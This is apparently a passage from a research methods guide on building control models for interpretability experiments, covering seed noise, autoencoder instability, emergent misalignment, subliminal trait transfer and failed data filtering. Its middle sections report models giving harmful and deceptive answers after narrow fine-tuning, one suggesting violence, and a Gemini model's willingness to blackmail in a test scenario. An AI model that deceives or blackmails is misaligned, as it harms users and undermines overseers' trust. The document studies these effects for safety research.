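Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock (8 + 6 = 2).

The networks learn to represent the numbers as points on a circle. The clock algorithm adds their angles. For 8 and 6, 240° plus 180° makes 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which for 8 and 6 lies towards 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the line gives the answer. The pizza algorithm fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle.

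The scores for a possible answer c show which algorithm a network uses:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Only the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale that is near 0 when the distance between the numbers determines the correct answer's score and near 1 when it makes no difference. Their main pizza network scored 0.17 and their main clock network 0.85.

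If one of these networks were the treated model, a method that correctly found the midpoint calculation in only one of them would seem to have found an effect of the planted property. It is less clear how often the seed alone causes such a switch. Zhong and colleagues' two main networks also differed in design, since the pizza network had no working attention. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network scored at least 0.976 on the same scale, whatever its seed or learning rule. Paired models normally share a design, so a complete change of algorithm may be uncommon.

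Later work also disputes how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives the pizza representation as a flattened projection of a shape that other networks learn. So whether two models use the same mechanism depends on the level of description, and researchers should choose that level before comparing the models.

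*Grokking Can Be Steered* also uses seeds as a baseline. The outputs of networks trained with the same learning rule and different seeds had a correlation of 0.446. Networks trained with different rules had similar correlations, from 0.427 to 0.467, so these low values are not good evidence that each rule leads to its own solution.

### When the dictionary has its own seed

An interpretability tool can add chance differences even when the models have none. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted two autoencoders to one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, and counted a feature as shared if its direction and its partner's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features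 were shared. For Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had more features, 30% were shared.

In each of nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so they were not simply noise.

Suppose a researcher fits one dictionary of 32,768 features to the ancestor and another to the fine-tuned model, then counts every unmatched feature as added by fine-tuning. At a match rate of 42%, she would count about 19,000 new features even if the two models were identical. It is also possible to make the opposite error and overstate how similar the features are. Paulo and Belrose suspect that another group matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 so well partly because all the dictionaries started from the same seed.

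One control is to fit a second dictionary to the ancestor with a new seed and use the mismatch between the ancestor's two dictionaries as the baseline. Another control is to fit a single dictionary to both models, as crosscoders do, but crosscoders have their own artefacts.

### One lesson, many changes

More seeds do not help when the planted data change several properties at once. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, after which it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

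*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two controls in Betley and colleagues' 2025 experiments. One model was trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, and neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because its code was nearly the same as the treated model's, so the harmful lesson seems to come from giving insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it.

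A matched control cannot remove this kind of spillover, because the planted data causes it. If a probe distinguishes a model trained on bad medical advice from a control trained on good advice, it may be responding to medical errors or to a general tendency to cause harm. A second model with a different planted property can separate the two explanations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. A method that gives the same output for all three has probably detected something they have in common.

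Domingues and colleagues measured how far the spillover extends. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training data. For each kind they computed

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 1 means that the model always misbehaves after fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the datasets for four of the models.

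| Model | Mean shift | Shift in deception | Change in general ability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 points | −11.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

Matched controls, available for 12 of the 13 datasets, had shifts near zero. The treated Ministral models also lost some general ability, so part of their apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because the LoRA adapter covered the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, so small differences between combinations mean little.

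Researchers who check for spillover with a single score can miss much of it. Most studies take that score from eight general questions by Betley and colleagues. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one of the eight behaviours.

The cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed. The strongest intervention comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identifies a small set of directions present in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead looks for an explanation in how similarly the base model represents the training data and other prompts.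 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations from before the narrow training could predict which prompts would later get misaligned answers.

The starting model is important in all three accounts. Researchers who repeat an experiment on another base model should therefore measure the spillover again, since it may be much larger or smaller.

### Traits that pass through numbers

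The reference model may also acquire the planted property through subliminal learning. In Cloud and colleagues' original experiments, a teacher model with a favourite animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated this with politicians in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, Qwen2.5 7B named him as its favourite in about 78% of answers. A control trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model did so in 0.06%. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

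Inspecting the data would probably not reveal the problem. In the same study, a simple classifier distinguished a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones with an AUC of only 0.53.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step d. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output depends on each weight. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step of size η to imitate those outputs, it moves by about ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is

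d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) gives the general result: a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues found transfer without the shared starting point that the guarantee assumes. They trained thousands of Pythia students on teachers' numbers and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did.

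| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance would produce far fewer such students even in the last row. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a letter-counting skill passed between copies of one model, but found no transfer to a different base model. These results are compatible with the table, because an effect this small would be easy to miss without thousands of runs. Tang and colleagues' strongest transfers between Pythia models also often needed long training that damaged the student's language ability.

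Leakage also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found no leakage with full fine-tuning under AdamW, the usual optimiser, but found some with plain gradient descent. Full fine-tuning may therefore make leakage less likely, but it does not rule it out.

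A planted property can leak into a control model if the model that wrote the control's ordinary training answers already had that property. In a hypothetical example, the treated model shows a behaviour in 80% of its answers, and leakage raises the control's rate from 5% to 30%. The measured effect is then 50 percentage points instead of 75. Correctly detecting the property in this control would also count as a false alarm.

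Researchers can prevent this by having a clean model write the ordinary answers. Tang and colleagues used placebo teachers, which were fine-tuned on similar documents with neutral details, such as lighthouses, in place of the animal. Researchers should also test the control with the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) it had in training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Researchers should test for related properties too. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same.

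### Why deleting examples may not clean the control

Filtering the planted property out of the training data is a common way to make a control, but it often fails. In a 2026 research update, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied traits such as Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data. The fine-tuned model doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were OLMo's original answers to the same prompts.

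For 734 of the prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. The trait disappeared when the team replaced only Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's, but hardly changed when the team deleted the prompts instead. The same happened with 540 role-playing prompts and the model's willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test scenario.

Gemini's other answers evidently contained enough of the trait to make up for the missing ones. The team counts this as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher and student had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, although the effects they found between different models were usually small. A simpler explanation is that the remaining answers contained milder versions of the trait, but the team has not identified them.

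A matched control with replaced answers is safer than one with deleted examples. Filters can also make the two datasets unequal. Tang and colleagues let student models write their own training text, then removed any text that mentioned animals. The filter took out about a quarter of the treated students' text but only 4% of the controls'. Researchers can correct for this by randomly removing text from the control until the two datasets are the same size.

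### What the starting model already knows

Both models may have learned the property in pretraining. Before the experiment's training, OLMo already mentioned submarines in a fifth of its answers to Szablewski and colleagues' military prompts. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the original models gave deceptive answers between 46% and 70% of the time. If a method detects such a property in both members of a pair, both findings may be correct, so the experiment is a poor test of the method.

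The DeepMind team saw signs of this in a third trait, the distress Gemini expresses when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. The trait was about equally strong whichever model wrote the training answers, but Gemini showed clearly more of it than OLMo after both were trained on the same OLMo data. That difference must come from something before fine-tuning.

Researchers can measure the property in the ancestor before training a model to have it, or choose something that pretraining could not have contained, such as the newly published passages in Huang and colleagues' memorisation experiments. An invented trigger word is only a partial solution, because the ancestor may already have learned the behaviour that the word triggers.

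### Controls that work against each other

| Source of the difference | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Two reference models differ as much as a treated and a reference model | Several runs per condition; a shared starting checkpoint |
| Hardware, software or learning-rate schedule | Models with the same seed drift apart | One setup for both models; a comparison of early checkpoints |
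| Different algorithms for one task | The supposed effect also appears in some reference models | Several seeds; a level of description chosen in advance |
| Dictionary seed | Two dictionaries for the same model do not match | A second dictionary for the ancestor, or one dictionary for both models |
| Spillover | The method gives the same output for other planted properties | Treated models with different properties; broad tests of behaviour and ability |
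| Subliminal learning | The control shows more of the property than its ancestor | Ordinary answers from a clean model |
| Failed filtering | The property survives deletion of the examples | Replaced answers, followed by a new behavioural test |
| Pretraining | The ancestor already shows the property | A measurement of the ancestor; a newly invented property |

Starting both models in a pair from the same point makes the unplanned differences between their training runs cancel, but it also makes subliminal transfer much stronger if the control is trained on answers from a model with the planted property. Without the shared start, the noise in the earlier example rose from 6.3 to 14.1 points, so researchers would need five times as many pairs for the same precision. It is usually better to keep the shared start, have a model without the planted property write the ordinary answers, and add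 a few pairs with separate starting points if the source of those answers is in doubt.

If different models write the planted and ordinary answers, the two datasets also differ in style, and an interpretability method may detect that difference. Having one clean model write both datasets, with different instructions for each, reduces this risk.

Replacing answers can also teach a model the opposite of the planted property, as with the preference pairs that Goodfire reversed. A method may then be detecting this opposite property instead of the planted one. Comparing each model with their common ancestor helps to show which of them changed.
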